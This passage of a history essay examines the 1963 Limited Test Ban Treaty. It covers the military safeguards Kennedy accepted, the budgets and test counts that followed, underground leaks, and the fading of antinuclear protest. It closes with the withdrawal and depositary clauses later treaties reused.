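On 14 August a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the administration for details of what such general language would mean in practice. General Taylor, the Chiefs' chairman, and Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, each replied by letter on 23 August. Both replies are in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a congressional hearing on funding for the safeguards.

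The two men set the same standards for underground testing. As far as feasible, the programme was to pursue the same goals as the tests the United States would have carried out without a treaty. It was to move at a pace that made full use of the laboratories, and the government would expand them if they proved too small. The treaty was to be the only limit on the programme. The military was asking for the treaty to affect weapons development as little as possible.

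### How Kennedy accepted them

Kennedy had already conceded much of this. On 8 August, four days before the Chiefs' statement, he told the Senate that the laboratories would maintain an active development programme, including underground tests. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had asked the laboratories on 23 July, two days before the negotiators initialled the treaty, to start planning for a quick return to atmospheric testing.

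At a press conference on 20 August, Kennedy promised "a vigorous series of tests" and said dredgers were already at work at Johnston Island, an American base in the Pacific, in case atmospheric testing had to resume.

The Senate's party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, still thought a formal statement would help. Kennedy wrote to them on 10 September with eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Several restated the safeguards. In others, he addressed worries that had little to do with testing. He said the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, a point former President Eisenhower had wanted clarified, or amount to recognition of East Germany.

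In the first assurance, Kennedy promised to carry underground testing forward "vigorously and diligently" and to provide the people and money for it. He hoped other countries would change their policies enough to allow a more comprehensive treaty, but "until that time our underground testing program will continue". Until there was such a treaty, a president who wanted to stop or even slow testing would have to explain why he was breaking a promise to the Senate.

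### Teller and the Senate vote

The treaty's best-known scientific opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. When he testified in August, his main concern was missile defence. He argued that to design a warhead that could destroy incoming missiles, the United States had to know the effects of nuclear explosions in the air and at high altitude, which it could learn only by testing there. The Soviets had carried out such tests in 1961 and 1962. Teller thought the treaty would stop the United States from catching up without reducing anyone's stockpile.

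General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, also opposed the treaty. He wanted clear military superiority and did not trust weapons that nobody had tested as complete systems. The Chiefs also took the lack of full-system tests seriously, and had told McNamara in July that pressure for an occasional full test under combat conditions would grow.

McNamara and the Chiefs answered some of these objections. McNamara testified that designers could check weapons of 10 megatons or more by testing smaller versions underground. The Chiefs said in their August statement that they had never regarded the very largest weapons as important, and that development of the American missile defence system did not depend on atmospheric tests. They admitted that both sides would have a less satisfactory defence than if they had kept testing in the atmosphere. Teller was therefore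 right that the treaty would prevent the United States from learning some things, but he and the Chiefs disagreed about how much that knowledge mattered.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, with 55 Democrats and 25 Republicans in favour. (Some reference works give 80 to 14, which conflicts with the accounts of the National Security Archive and the JFK Library.) Dirksen, whose support mattered for Republican votes, had been sceptical of Kennedy's talks with Moscow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 history of the safeguards, written for Congress, Kennedy's letter was instrumental in winning Dirksen's support.

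### What the safeguards cost

Five weeks later the AEC's leaders explained to Congress how they would carry out the promises. They had more than doubled their weapons-testing budget for the fiscal year from July 1963 to June 1964.

| AEC weapons testing, fiscal year 1964 | Original budget ($ million) | Revised budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests in Nevada | 52.5 | 93.9 |
| Laboratories' work on the tests | 35.5 | 36.7 |
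| Readiness for tests in the Pacific | 6.0 | 73.2 |
| Total | 94.0 | 203.8 |

About three-fifths of the increase was for atmospheric tests that the United States never carried out. The AEC planned to spend $121 million over 20 months on instruments, rockets, specially equipped aircraft and construction in the Pacific, then $20 million to $25 million a year to keep everything ready. The Defense Department was spending another $42 million at Johnston Island, mostly to enlarge it. The goal was to be able to test stockpiled weapons within two months of a decision, new designs within three, and the effects of explosions within six.

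The AEC paid for the increase with money left over from the year before and savings on uranium deliveries, so it did not ask for a larger operating appropriation that year. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman on the committee, thought the sums were much too small. He estimated that the safeguards would need about $1 billion in capital spending and $250 million a year after that.

The laboratories also wanted new buildings. On 22 August the AEC asked them what they needed, and it had their lists within a day. The result was a bill for twelve projects totaling $17.9 million, among them a radiochemistry building and a cafeteria extension at Livermore. Officials had turned down several of these in the previous budget. The Bureau of the Budget had refused an occupational health laboratory at Los Alamos, for example, because the staff already had space, though it was crowded.

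Hosmer asked why such projects had suddenly become urgent. Major General Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's military division, replied that the government wanted "to show the people in the laboratory that weapons work is still important". Hosmer suggested that the buildings were partly there to give scientists "eyeball evidence" of this, and Betts agreed. The exchange is good evidence that Safeguard B gave the laboratories a bargaining advantage they had lacked a few months earlier. But the Bureau of the Budget still struck out a $4.75 million biomedical building at Livermore, because its main purpose had little to do with the safeguards.

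### Counting the tests

A common way to measure the treaty's effect is to compare the number of tests in the decade before it with the number in the decade after. According to the figures usually quoted, American tests rose by 44 per cent, from 268 in 1953 to 1962 to 385 in 1963 to 1972, while Soviet tests fell by 28 per cent, from 218 to 157.

One of these figures is wrong. Yearly counts based on the US Energy Department's official list confirm the 268 American tests, but they give 385 for the nine years to 1971 and 412 for the full ten. The American increase was therefore 54 per cent. These counts add up to 1,030 American tests in all, excluding the 24 held jointly with Britain. Standard yearly counts for the Soviet Union confirm both Soviet figures. For 1962, the yearly counts also match the record total of 178 tests that Kimball and Boese report: 96 by the United States, 79 by the Soviet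 Union, and three by Britain and France.

The decade chosen as the baseline is a bigger problem. It includes a moratorium of nearly three years, then a rush of tests by both sides, so hardly any year in it was close to the average.

| Period | American tests | Per year | Soviet tests | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1958 | 162 | 27 | 80 | 13 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1962 | 106 | 53 | 138 | 69 |
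| 1963–1972 | 412 | 41 | 157 | 16 |

After 1963, both countries tested more often than they had before the moratorium, the United States by about half and the Soviet Union by nearly a fifth. But both tested less often than in 1961 and 1962, the United States by about a fifth and the Soviet Union by more than three-quarters. Compared with the average for the whole earlier decade, excluding the months of the moratorium, the American rate barely changed, from about 38 tests a year to 41, while the Soviet rate fell by about half, from about 30 to 16.

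None of these baselines is clearly the right one. Before the moratorium, the United States had fewer types of missile to arm, and in 1961 and 1962 both sides were testing designs that had accumulated during the pause. A critic arguing that the treaty increased testing will naturally choose the years before the moratorium, and a defender will choose 1961 and 1962. The figures do show that the treaty neither reduced American testing below its 1950s level nor started a new surge.

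The totals also combine atmospheric and underground tests. Gerber (2023) writes in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that underground testing increased after the treaty. That is true of the Soviet Union, and of the United States if one compares the 1960s with the 1950s, when it conducted only 22 underground tests before the moratorium. But the steep rise in American underground testing came before the treaty. The American total had reached 89 by the end of 1962, so the United States carried out 67 underground tests in the fifteen and a half months after it resumed testing, or about 52 a year. Over the next decade it averaged about 41 tests a year, nearly all underground.

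The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, so its testers had to develop a new way of working. They had preferred to test in the atmosphere, where large explosions cost less. They conducted no tests in 1963 and nine in 1964, then built up to 24 by 1972, when the United States conducted 27. The early gap between the two countries was therefore probably due more to how well prepared each was in 1963 than to Soviet restraint.

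### What the laboratories could do underground

To test underground, engineers lower a device down a deep shaft or place it at the end of a tunnel, surround it with instruments and seal the opening. The instruments have to send their readings in the instant before the explosion destroys them. This takes drilling and construction that an air drop doesn't need. Test construction in Nevada accounted for $25.5 million of the $41.4 million the AEC added to its underground budget for 1964.

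In 1963 nobody knew how much the laboratories could learn from underground tests, but they learned a great deal. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, credited the tests held since 1963 with making possible two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III. Without the tests, he said, the United States would have had systems at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske was defending a programme he helped to run and may have exaggerated, but the missiles existed and their warheads had been developed through underground tests.

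Both missiles carried several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target. Minuteman III had three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually had about ten. A missile can lift only so much, so designers needed warheads that were small and light for their yield. The warheads also had to survive the radiation from a defender's nuclear explosions. Underground tests suited both needs, because the explosions were small enough to contain and engineers could expose warhead parts to the radiation from an explosion in a tunnel. The AEC's revised budget for 1964 already included $10 million for equipment to test this kind of radiation hardening.

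Missiles with multiple warheads made the arms race harder to control because each side could add thousands of warheads without building more missiles. They are perhaps the best evidence that a ban on atmospheric tests did little to restrain weapons development. They are weaker evidence that the treaty caused that development, since designers could have tested the same warheads underground or in the air if the Moscow talks had failed.

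The treaty did stop both sides from exploding devices of tens of megatons, studying high-altitude bursts directly, or holding the training exercises with live battlefield nuclear weapons that the Chiefs had wanted. The limit on size was less strict than the Chiefs had feared in July 1963, when they doubted whether the United States had a site for underground tests in the megaton range. That October the AEC was planning larger tests at Pahute Mesa, a remote part of the Nevada site. In November 1971 it exploded a device of nearly five megatons under Amchitka, an island off Alaska, to test a warhead for the American missile defence system. Designers could test the warhead's explosive power underground, but they still could not see how it would perform at the height where it was meant to work.

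### Radioactive leaks

The rock above an underground explosion did not always hold, and some tests released debris into the air.

On 15 January 1965 Soviet engineers exploded a device of about 140 kilotons at Chagan, near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. They wanted to dig a reservoir, so they buried the device shallow enough to blast out a crater. The explosion also threw radioactive debris into the air, some of which reached Japan. The US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials answered that the explosion had taken place underground and that the amount of debris was insignificant, and Washington let the matter drop.

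On 18 December 1970, the United States tested a weapon of about 10 kilotons, code-named Baneberry, some 270 metres underground in Nevada. Minutes after the explosion, a crack unexpectedly opened in the ground near the shaft, and a radioactive cloud rose about three kilometres. It contaminated dozens of workers at the site. The AEC stopped testing for about six months while it revised its rules for choosing sites and sealing shafts, then resumed.

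The two cases raise different legal questions. The treaty forbids only leaks that cross a border, so a small leak near a frontier may violate it even when a bad one in the middle of a large country does not. Chagan's debris left Soviet territory, so on a plain reading the explosion violated the treaty.

The United States had several reasons not to press the point. Its own tests sometimes leaked. It also hoped to use nuclear explosions for excavation, which Kennedy had assured the Senate he would pursue, and a strict reading of the debris rule would have made these projects harder. The treaty set up no body to hear complaints, and its only remedy, withdrawal, would have brought back far more fallout than the leak. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule through repeated leaks, but it did not leave the treaty.

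The Chiefs had predicted in 1963 that other governments would press the United States to ignore violations. In the Chagan case, American officials chose to ignore one with little outside pressure. They treated the treaty as a ban on deliberate atmospheric tests and tolerated small breaches of its other terms. This preserved the treaty, but it also meant radioactive leaks seldom created pressure to stop underground testing.

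### Whether the treaty caused the underground programme

Kimball and Boese write that the treaty did not end nuclear testing but "merely drove it underground", and that Kennedy accepted this in exchange for the Chiefs' support. The AEC's testimony only partly supports the first claim, because American testing had largely moved underground already. Annual spending on underground tests rose from about $8 million to almost $100 million within eight to ten months of fiscal year 1962. Betts told the committee in October 1963 that the laboratories had settled into a steady level of underground testing over the past two years. The government was also free to test in the air during that period.

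The same hearing provides better evidence for the ceiling view. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, testified that the safeguards had raised the number of underground tests above the plan for the year. The published record omits the numbers, which were secret. With the laboratories' share included, the budget for this work rose from $88.0 million to $130.6 million. Yet the AEC told the committee that the revised spending would be about the same as the year before. Together, these statements imply that the AEC had been planning to cut underground testing by roughly a third, and that the safeguards cancelled the cut.

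So in its first year the treaty led to more underground tests than the government had intended, but no more than it had just been conducting. Even the extra tests may not have been a net addition, because before July 1963 the AEC was preparing for another atmospheric series in the Pacific. If its planners expected to do some experiments there, the added underground tests partly replaced atmospheric ones, as the Chiefs' standards required. The public record doesn't show how many of the added tests were replacements and how many were net additions.

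The safeguards also probably don't explain the pace of testing after that. American tests rose to 56 in 1968 and fell to 24 in 1971 while the same promise was in force. Missile programmes and budgets explain these swings better, and both would have existed without the treaty.

The safeguards probably mattered more as a standing obligation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported periodically to the Defense Secretary on how well the government was meeting them. The Chiefs' *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) covers the fifteenth report, from July 1977, which rated support for underground testing and for the laboratories only "marginally adequate". In March 1977, when President Carter's officials were already discussing a comprehensive ban, the Chiefs had called an aggressive underground programme essential and cited the safeguards as a reason. A promise Kennedy had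 made to get the 1963 treaty through the Senate had become part of the military's case for testing.

Later governments revised some of Kennedy's promises once the military need had faded. Atmospheric tests came to seem less necessary as the laboratories learned more from underground tests, and keeping the Pacific facilities ready was expensive. In January 1976 President Ford reduced Safeguard C to keeping a basic capability to resume atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress forbade spending on even that. When the Senate approved two further testing treaties in 1990, it changed the wording of Safeguard A from "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" tests to "effective and continuing" ones. The underground programme kept its protection longer because the laboratories and the armed forces kept finding uses for it.

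### Whether the treaty could have passed without them

The usual defence of the bargain is that there would have been no treaty without it. Some version of the safeguards was very likely necessary. Burr and Montford credit the Chiefs' conditional approval with neutralizing important opposition, and the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* describes the original safeguards as a way to win sceptics' support.

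Kennedy may have promised more than he needed to, but a weaker promise would have gained him little and put the treaty at risk. The treaty was popular and the final margin was comfortable, so he might have put a time limit on the promise of vigorous testing or tied it to particular weapons. However, he had to decide in August, before anyone could count on 80 votes, and he intended to continue underground tests anyway.

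The defence does not rebut the view that having no treaty would have been better than having this one. Anyone who holds that view has to accept that the United States was already testing underground at a high rate and that, without the treaty, both sides could have kept testing in the atmosphere too. The laboratories would have had no evident reason to stop. Any pressure to end testing altogether would have had to come from outside the weapons programme, mainly from people frightened of fallout.

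## What happened to public pressure once fallout fell

Fallout had made nuclear testing an everyday health concern, and millions of people with no interest in weapons policy wanted the tests stopped. The treaty ended most of the fallout. According to the ceiling view, many of these people then had no reason to mind underground tests in Nevada or Kazakhstan, and the campaign for a comprehensive ban lost their support. Lawrence Wittner, an American historian of the antinuclear movement, describes this mechanism in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023), though he also considers the treaty a turning point that showed arms control was feasible.

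The mechanism requires that fallout was the main reason people opposed testing, and that their opposition faded because of the treaty rather than the Cuban crisis, civil rights or Vietnam.

### The movement against testing

Strontium-90 was probably the radioactive substance in fallout that worried parents most. The body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in children's bones and teeth. Starting in the late 1950s, a citizens' committee in St. Louis collected some 300,000 baby teeth and found that the strontium in them had risen with the testing.

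Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate, predicted in 1957 that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects. The next year he released a petition for a test ban treaty. According to Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*, 11,000 scientists from 49 countries had signed it, including 2,875 Americans.

The most important American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which began in 1957 and grew to about 25,000 members. It relied on famous sponsors and striking advertisements. One showed Benjamin Spock, author of the country's best-known guide to raising children, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd, who later co-sponsored the resolution for a partial ban, accused SANE of harbouring communists. Its leaders responded by excluding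 communists, and many younger activists left in disgust. Other groups formed too, including Women Strike for Peace, which started in 1961 and quickly organized demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. In February 1962 some 5,000 students came to Washington to lobby and march.

American support for a test ban also rose, from 20 per cent in 1954 polls to 63 per cent in 1957. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the testing moratorium to continue, as Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of how American concern about nuclear weapons faded after 1963.

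Officials noticed the public pressure. Secretary of State Dulles warned Eisenhower that the political losses from continued testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, not the arms controllers inside the government, with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers himself, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the protesters' part.

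People also feared nuclear war itself, and this fear is hard to separate from fear of fallout in the polls and protests of the time. The government had schools hold air-raid drills, and during the 1961 Berlin crisis it hastily printed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. SANE's speakers called for an end to the arms race as well as to testing. But fallout was the one nuclear danger already reaching people in their food, and a test ban was a simple remedy for protesters to demand.

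### Fallout after the treaty

A large explosion in the atmosphere carries much of its debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for a year or more before coming down. Debris from the record tests of 1961 and 1962 was therefore still landing when the treaty entered into force. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average annual dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By 2000 it had dropped to around 0.005 millisieverts. Strontium-90 in milk peaked in 1963 and 1964 and then declined.

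Such small doses can still cause many deaths when billions of people receive them. In 2006 three researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that external radiation from fallout might eventually cause about 22,000 cancers, half of them fatal, among Americans alive in the early 1950s, compared with about 60 million cancers from all causes in the same population. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning group, estimated in 1991 that atmospheric tests would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million in all. The larger figure includes deaths over thousands of years from carbon-14, which decays slowly. Both fallout estimates assume that cancer risk stays proportional to dose even at these low levels, which researchers cannot check directly.

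Most of those deaths come from tests that took place before the treaty. How many more the treaty prevented depends on how much the three powers would otherwise have tested in the atmosphere. It prevented a great many if they would have continued as in 1962, but few if Moscow would have matched Kennedy's June 1963 promise not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests.

French and Chinese tests still produced some fallout, as did leaks from underground tests, the worst of them at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. But the danger that had filled newspapers in 1959 was mostly over by the late 1960s, in large part because of the treaty.

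### How far activism declined

The evidence for a decline in the United States is plentiful but uneven. The last row of this table, which covers the whole world, points the other way.

| Measure | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Americans naming war as the country's most urgent problem | 64% in 1959 | 16% in 1965 |
| Delegates at the Student Peace Union's national convention | hundreds | 25 in spring 1964 |
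| American magazine articles on nuclear weapons | steep rise in 1954 | steep fall after 1963 |
| People on antinuclear Easter marches, all countries | 200,000 in 1962 | 500,000 in 1964 |

The poll figures show the largest change but give little indication of when it happened. The Berlin and Cuban crises, the treaty and the first large American deployments to Vietnam all came between 1959 and 1965, and any of them could have changed the answers. The question was also about war, particularly nuclear war, so the drop is evidence about fear of war more than about fear of fallout.

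The Student Peace Union is better evidence because its collapse can be dated. The group had chapters on dozens of campuses, and in early 1962 it held the largest disarmament vigil yet held at the White House. It disbanded after its poorly attended 1964 convention. That January, Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had already written that peace movements had flourished a year earlier and Americans had seemed to be coming to grips with the problem, but that their attention had since turned elsewhere.

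The figures for the marches come from Wittner's *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998). The growth came partly from new countries joining, with marches in 13 countries in 1962 and 20 in 1964, and partly from average turnout per country, which rose from about 15,000 to 25,000. Outside the United States, the movement was still growing some eight months after the treaty was signed, though within a few years it had almost vanished there too.

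The difference may lie in what the protesters wanted. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which ran the best-known Easter march, wanted Britain to give up its bombs, and the treaty did not require that. The American groups had organized mainly against testing. If so, protest faded first where the treaty had met the protesters' main demand, as the mechanism would predict. However, this inference rests on two sets of figures that measure different things, and a student group with 25 delegates may just have been badly run.

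### Cuba, civil rights and Vietnam

Boyer rejects two popular explanations for why the protests stopped. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people numb themselves to a danger too terrible to think about, and other writers blamed the influence of the armed forces and their contractors. Boyer objects that both the terror and that influence were present throughout the 1950s, when people protested, so neither can explain the change.

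The same test counts against two of Boyer's own suggestions. He thinks that enthusiasm for civil nuclear power crowded out fear of the bomb, and that deterrence theory reassured people by presenting weapons as a way to prevent war. But by his own account, the power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and the government publicised deterrence theory widely only toward the end of McNamara's time as Defense Secretary, which ended in 1968. Both came too late to have started the public quiet about nuclear weapons, though they may have prolonged it.

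Relief after the Cuban crisis is harder to rule out. Rabinowitch listed the easing of the Cuban conflict alongside the treaty and the signs of a thaw with Moscow. But two things suggest that relief alone was not enough. He described the movement as still flourishing around the start of 1963, two months after the crisis. Boyer also notes that in earlier years American opposition to testing had weakened when tension with Moscow rose and surged when it eased. If that pattern held, the calmer months after Cuba should have brought more demands for a ban. They did at first, but the demands faded after the treaty even though the thaw continued.

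The civil rights movement drew away some of the most energetic young activists. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main radical student organization of the decade, took its methods from black activists' sit-ins and marches. In 1963 and 1964 it sent organizers into poor neighbourhoods, where they found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. This explanation fits the timing well, but students who had marched against tests in 1962 were free to choose a new cause partly because the old one seemed settled. SDS said something close to this in its 1963 manifesto, written soon after the treaty was announced. The manifesto cited the agreement as a sign that the Kennedy administration understood the need to avoid nuclear war, and SDS would concentrate on other things. This is perhaps the most direct evidence of the treaty's effect on activists, because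 the manifesto gave SDS's reasons before anyone knew that the antinuclear movement would collapse.

The Vietnam War is the usual explanation for the decline in public pressure, and for SANE it is largely right. At a July 1966 board meeting, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war. The board agreed that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. In 1967 the group split over how closely to work with the radical wing of the antiwar movement, and its founder Norman Cousins and its director Donald Keys resigned. Membership then fell steeply, according to EBSCO's history of the organization, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

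Vietnam came too late to explain the first drop in the movement as a whole. The major escalation began in February 1965, a year after the Student Peace Union had fallen apart. One student group at the University of Wisconsin, founded to oppose testing, did turn abruptly to Vietnam as early as the autumn of 1963. But only a small minority were concerned about the war then, and it probably would not have displaced nuclear testing so easily unless testing had already lost its urgency.

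By 1969, at the height of the Vietnam War, 63 per cent of Americans named Vietnam among the country's two or three main problems, and 2 per cent named the danger of nuclear war. The war can explain figures like these, but not why activists stayed quiet after it ended. In 1975, the year the last Americans left Saigon, the new editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was complaining of public apathy, and protest revived only toward the end of the decade.

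The dates suggest that the treaty, together with the wider thaw, started the American decline, and that Vietnam deepened and prolonged it. Exhaustion probably contributed too. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner writes that some activists retreated into private life after a decade of struggle.

### Safer food or a reassuring treaty

Protest began to decline because people heard that the governments had stopped atmospheric tests, and perhaps because they saw the governments agree on anything at all. Lower exposure to fallout cannot have been the cause, because when the Student Peace Union disbanded in the spring of 1964, American children were still drinking milk with nearly as much strontium-90 as it had ever contained.

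In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that protest movements in general shrink when political institutions appear able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it, because huge demonstrations then seem less necessary. Fatigue alone seldom ends them. By this reasoning, arms control protects the arms race, since leaders can say that they already want what the protesters want and are negotiating for it. An essay in The New York Review of Books, written around 1970, said more angrily that the peace movement's apparent triumph of 1963 had been "a bonanza for the military".

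An informal halt would also have stopped the atmospheric tests, so it matters for judging the treaty whether people relaxed because the tests had stopped or because the governments had signed an agreement.

Boyer's evidence supports both explanations. He describes how nuclear weapons felt less immediate once tests no longer produced mushroom clouds for television or scares about fallout in milk, and how the treaties of the period gave an appearance of progress. Public pressure declined quickly in 1963 and 1964, which fits reassurance better, but the decline also lasted, which fits invisibility, since underground tests gave journalists little to show for years afterwards.

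He also concedes that people had some reason to worry less. Nuclear arsenals grew after 1963, but governments were less likely to use them than they had been during the Berlin and Cuban crises. A citizen who cared mainly about avoiding war could sensibly have relaxed even though testing continued.

### Protests over missile defence and Amchitka

Protest was still possible after tests moved underground. In the late 1960s the Pentagon planned a missile defence system whose interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. Some were to be based near large cities, and residents who had not protested about missiles in distant silos objected to having them nearby. In 1969 SANE took up the campaign, President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, and the Senate approved the system by a very narrow margin.

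Boyer gives this campaign little weight, saying the debate stayed mostly among strategists, a few columnists and arms control specialists. His evidence is a 1967 remark by Wiesner about the lack of public concern, but that was two years before the Senate vote, and Boyer's own footnotes include reports of rallies and grassroots action in 1969. Public concern about nuclear weapons had therefore faded less than his title suggests. But the campaign was about a weapon and where to put it, and few participants asked for an end to underground tests.

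The United States did face protests over an underground test of its missile defence warhead, held on the Alaskan island of Amchitka in November 1971. Many people in Alaska, Canada and Japan feared that the explosion would set off an earthquake or a tidal wave, or leak radiation into the sea. Thousands of Canadians had already blocked border crossings over a smaller test there in 1969. In September 1971 activists set out from Vancouver in a fishing boat, hoping to stop the test by being at the island. They never reached it, but their committee became Greenpeace. Opponents took the case to the US Supreme Court, which refused by four votes to three to halt the test.

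The test went ahead without the disaster people had feared, and a few months later the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it was giving up the site. This was a real but limited success for the protesters. The danger at Amchitka came from setting off a very large explosion in an earthquake zone next to a fishing ground, and the government could remove it by holding smaller tests in Nevada. As in 1963, officials could end the harm people had protested about without ending the tests.

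### Whether fallout could have carried a comprehensive ban

Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1958 moratorium on all tests, including underground ones. Eisenhower and Dulles both worried about world opinion when they agreed to it. Nearly all tests at that time took place in the open, so stopping fallout practically meant stopping tests. By 1963 the American laboratories knew how to continue underground, so a government could meet the demand to stop fallout and still keep testing.

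France and China stayed outside the treaty, so they are the closest available test of whether continued fallout would have forced governments to give up testing altogether. French tests in the Pacific provoked boycotts and protest voyages, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. France responded by moving its tests underground after 1974 and continued them until 1996. China also moved its tests underground after 1980.

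The comparison is imperfect, because by the 1970s the 1963 treaty had made underground testing respectable and given France an easy compromise. Without that precedent, the protesters might have held out for more. Still, London and Washington had been offering to exempt underground tests since 1959, before the precedent existed. A government under pressure about fallout could relieve it by moving tests underground, so more pressure would probably have produced the partial ban sooner rather than a comprehensive one.

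A better argument for the ceiling view is that fallout gave the movement an audience that its leaders could have turned toward the arms race as a whole. SANE's leaders had always wanted more than an end to fallout, but after 1963 far fewer people listened to them. The early 1980s show that the public could, in principle, be rallied against the arms race with hardly any fallout to alarm it. After the Reagan administration talked loosely about nuclear war, nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and polls put support for the freeze at 70 per cent or more. But those people were moved by fear of war, which had faded after 1963, partly because relations with Moscow really did improve.

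The treaty also seems to have changed how strongly people felt about testing more than which side they took. In April 1986, when American tests had been underground for more than twenty years, a Gallup poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* found that 56 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to join a Soviet moratorium and 35 per cent were opposed. Support for a ban had been only slightly higher in 1957, at 63 per cent, although the questions differed. President Reagan said the tests were vital to national security and continued them. A majority of about that size had worried a president in 1958 because many of the people in it were frightened for their children, but by 1986 Reagan could ignore one with few consequences.

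## What the treaty passed on to later US-Soviet agreements

Diplomats kept working on arms control after most of the public had lost interest. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had both joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit; the NPT of 1968; and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each side's defences against long-range missiles.

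The 1963 treaty may have helped later US-Soviet agreements by providing provisions to reuse and by improving relations enough to make further talks easier. The reuse can be checked by comparing the texts. The effect on relations is harder to isolate, because the Cuban crisis, spy satellites and the growth of the Soviet missile force were changing them at the same time.

### The withdrawal clause

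Kennedy's negotiators wanted a right to leave the treaty if another country's nuclear explosions threatened American security. They were thinking mainly of China, which was close to testing its first bomb. Gromyko opposed any withdrawal clause. On 19 July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he argued that it would make a bad impression on the public and imply that some unnamed state was likely to violate the treaty. He also thought it unnecessary, because a state that wanted to leave for "supreme considerations" could do so by exercising its sovereign rights.

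The Soviets then offered a looser withdrawal clause. The State Department replied, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that this would make the treaty "totally illusory", since a party could cancel it on 90 days' notice for any reason, and that the Senate would undoubtedly reject it. It suggested that Harriman explain the difference between a state's power to break a treaty and its right to leave under the treaty's terms.

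The final withdrawal clause, which referred to "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", included the link to the treaty's subject that the Americans wanted. It also accused nobody and left each government to judge for itself, as Gromyko wanted, in words close to his own.

The NPT repeats the test ban's withdrawal clause almost word for word, but it also requires a departing state to explain the extraordinary events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The ABM Treaty uses the same formula with six months' notice instead of three. The Outer Space Treaty lets a party leave on a year's notice without giving a reason.

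Governments have used the withdrawal clauses copied from the test ban treaty. North Korea invoked the NPT's in 1993 and again in 2003, and the United States used the ABM Treaty's to leave in 2002. But copying the wording probably shortened later negotiations only a little, since Harriman and Gromyko had settled the original within the ten days of the Moscow talks. It may have helped more that the Senate had already accepted the formula once.

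### Three capitals to sign in

A treaty usually has one depositary, a government or an official such as the UN Secretary-General, that keeps the original text and receives the papers of states that join. In 1963 this clerical job was politically awkward because each superpower would have turned away a government that the other wanted to include. The United States did not recognize East Germany or Communist China, and the Soviet Union did not recognize Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan.

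The negotiators therefore made Washington, London and Moscow all depositaries, and a government could sign in any of the three capitals that would accept its signature. East Germany signed in Moscow, and Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan signed in Washington.

On the day they initialled the treaty, the two sides were still quarrelling about how unrecognized governments would join. Harriman wanted an exchange of letters on the question. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* records Gromyko's complaint that Harriman's letter was an attempt to make Moscow accept Chiang's adherence as legitimate. Gromyko said he could turn his head away and take any letter Harriman liked, because its contents did not interest the Soviet Union. Hailsham suggested that a country might be bound by the treaty without formally acceding, but Gromyko thought this was much the same as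 the American position.

The Outer Space Treaty and the NPT name the same three depositaries as the test ban treaty. This arrangement was particularly useful for the NPT because Moscow cared most about West Germany's signature and wanted East Germany to join on equal terms, while Bonn and Washington still refused to recognize the East German state. The copied wording dealt with a problem that might otherwise have held up an agreement, although diplomats could perhaps have invented the device in 1967 without the precedent.

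The problem faded in the early 1970s, after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations and both German states became members. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary of the CTBT. The ABM Treaty had only two parties and needed no such arrangement.

### Verification without inspectors

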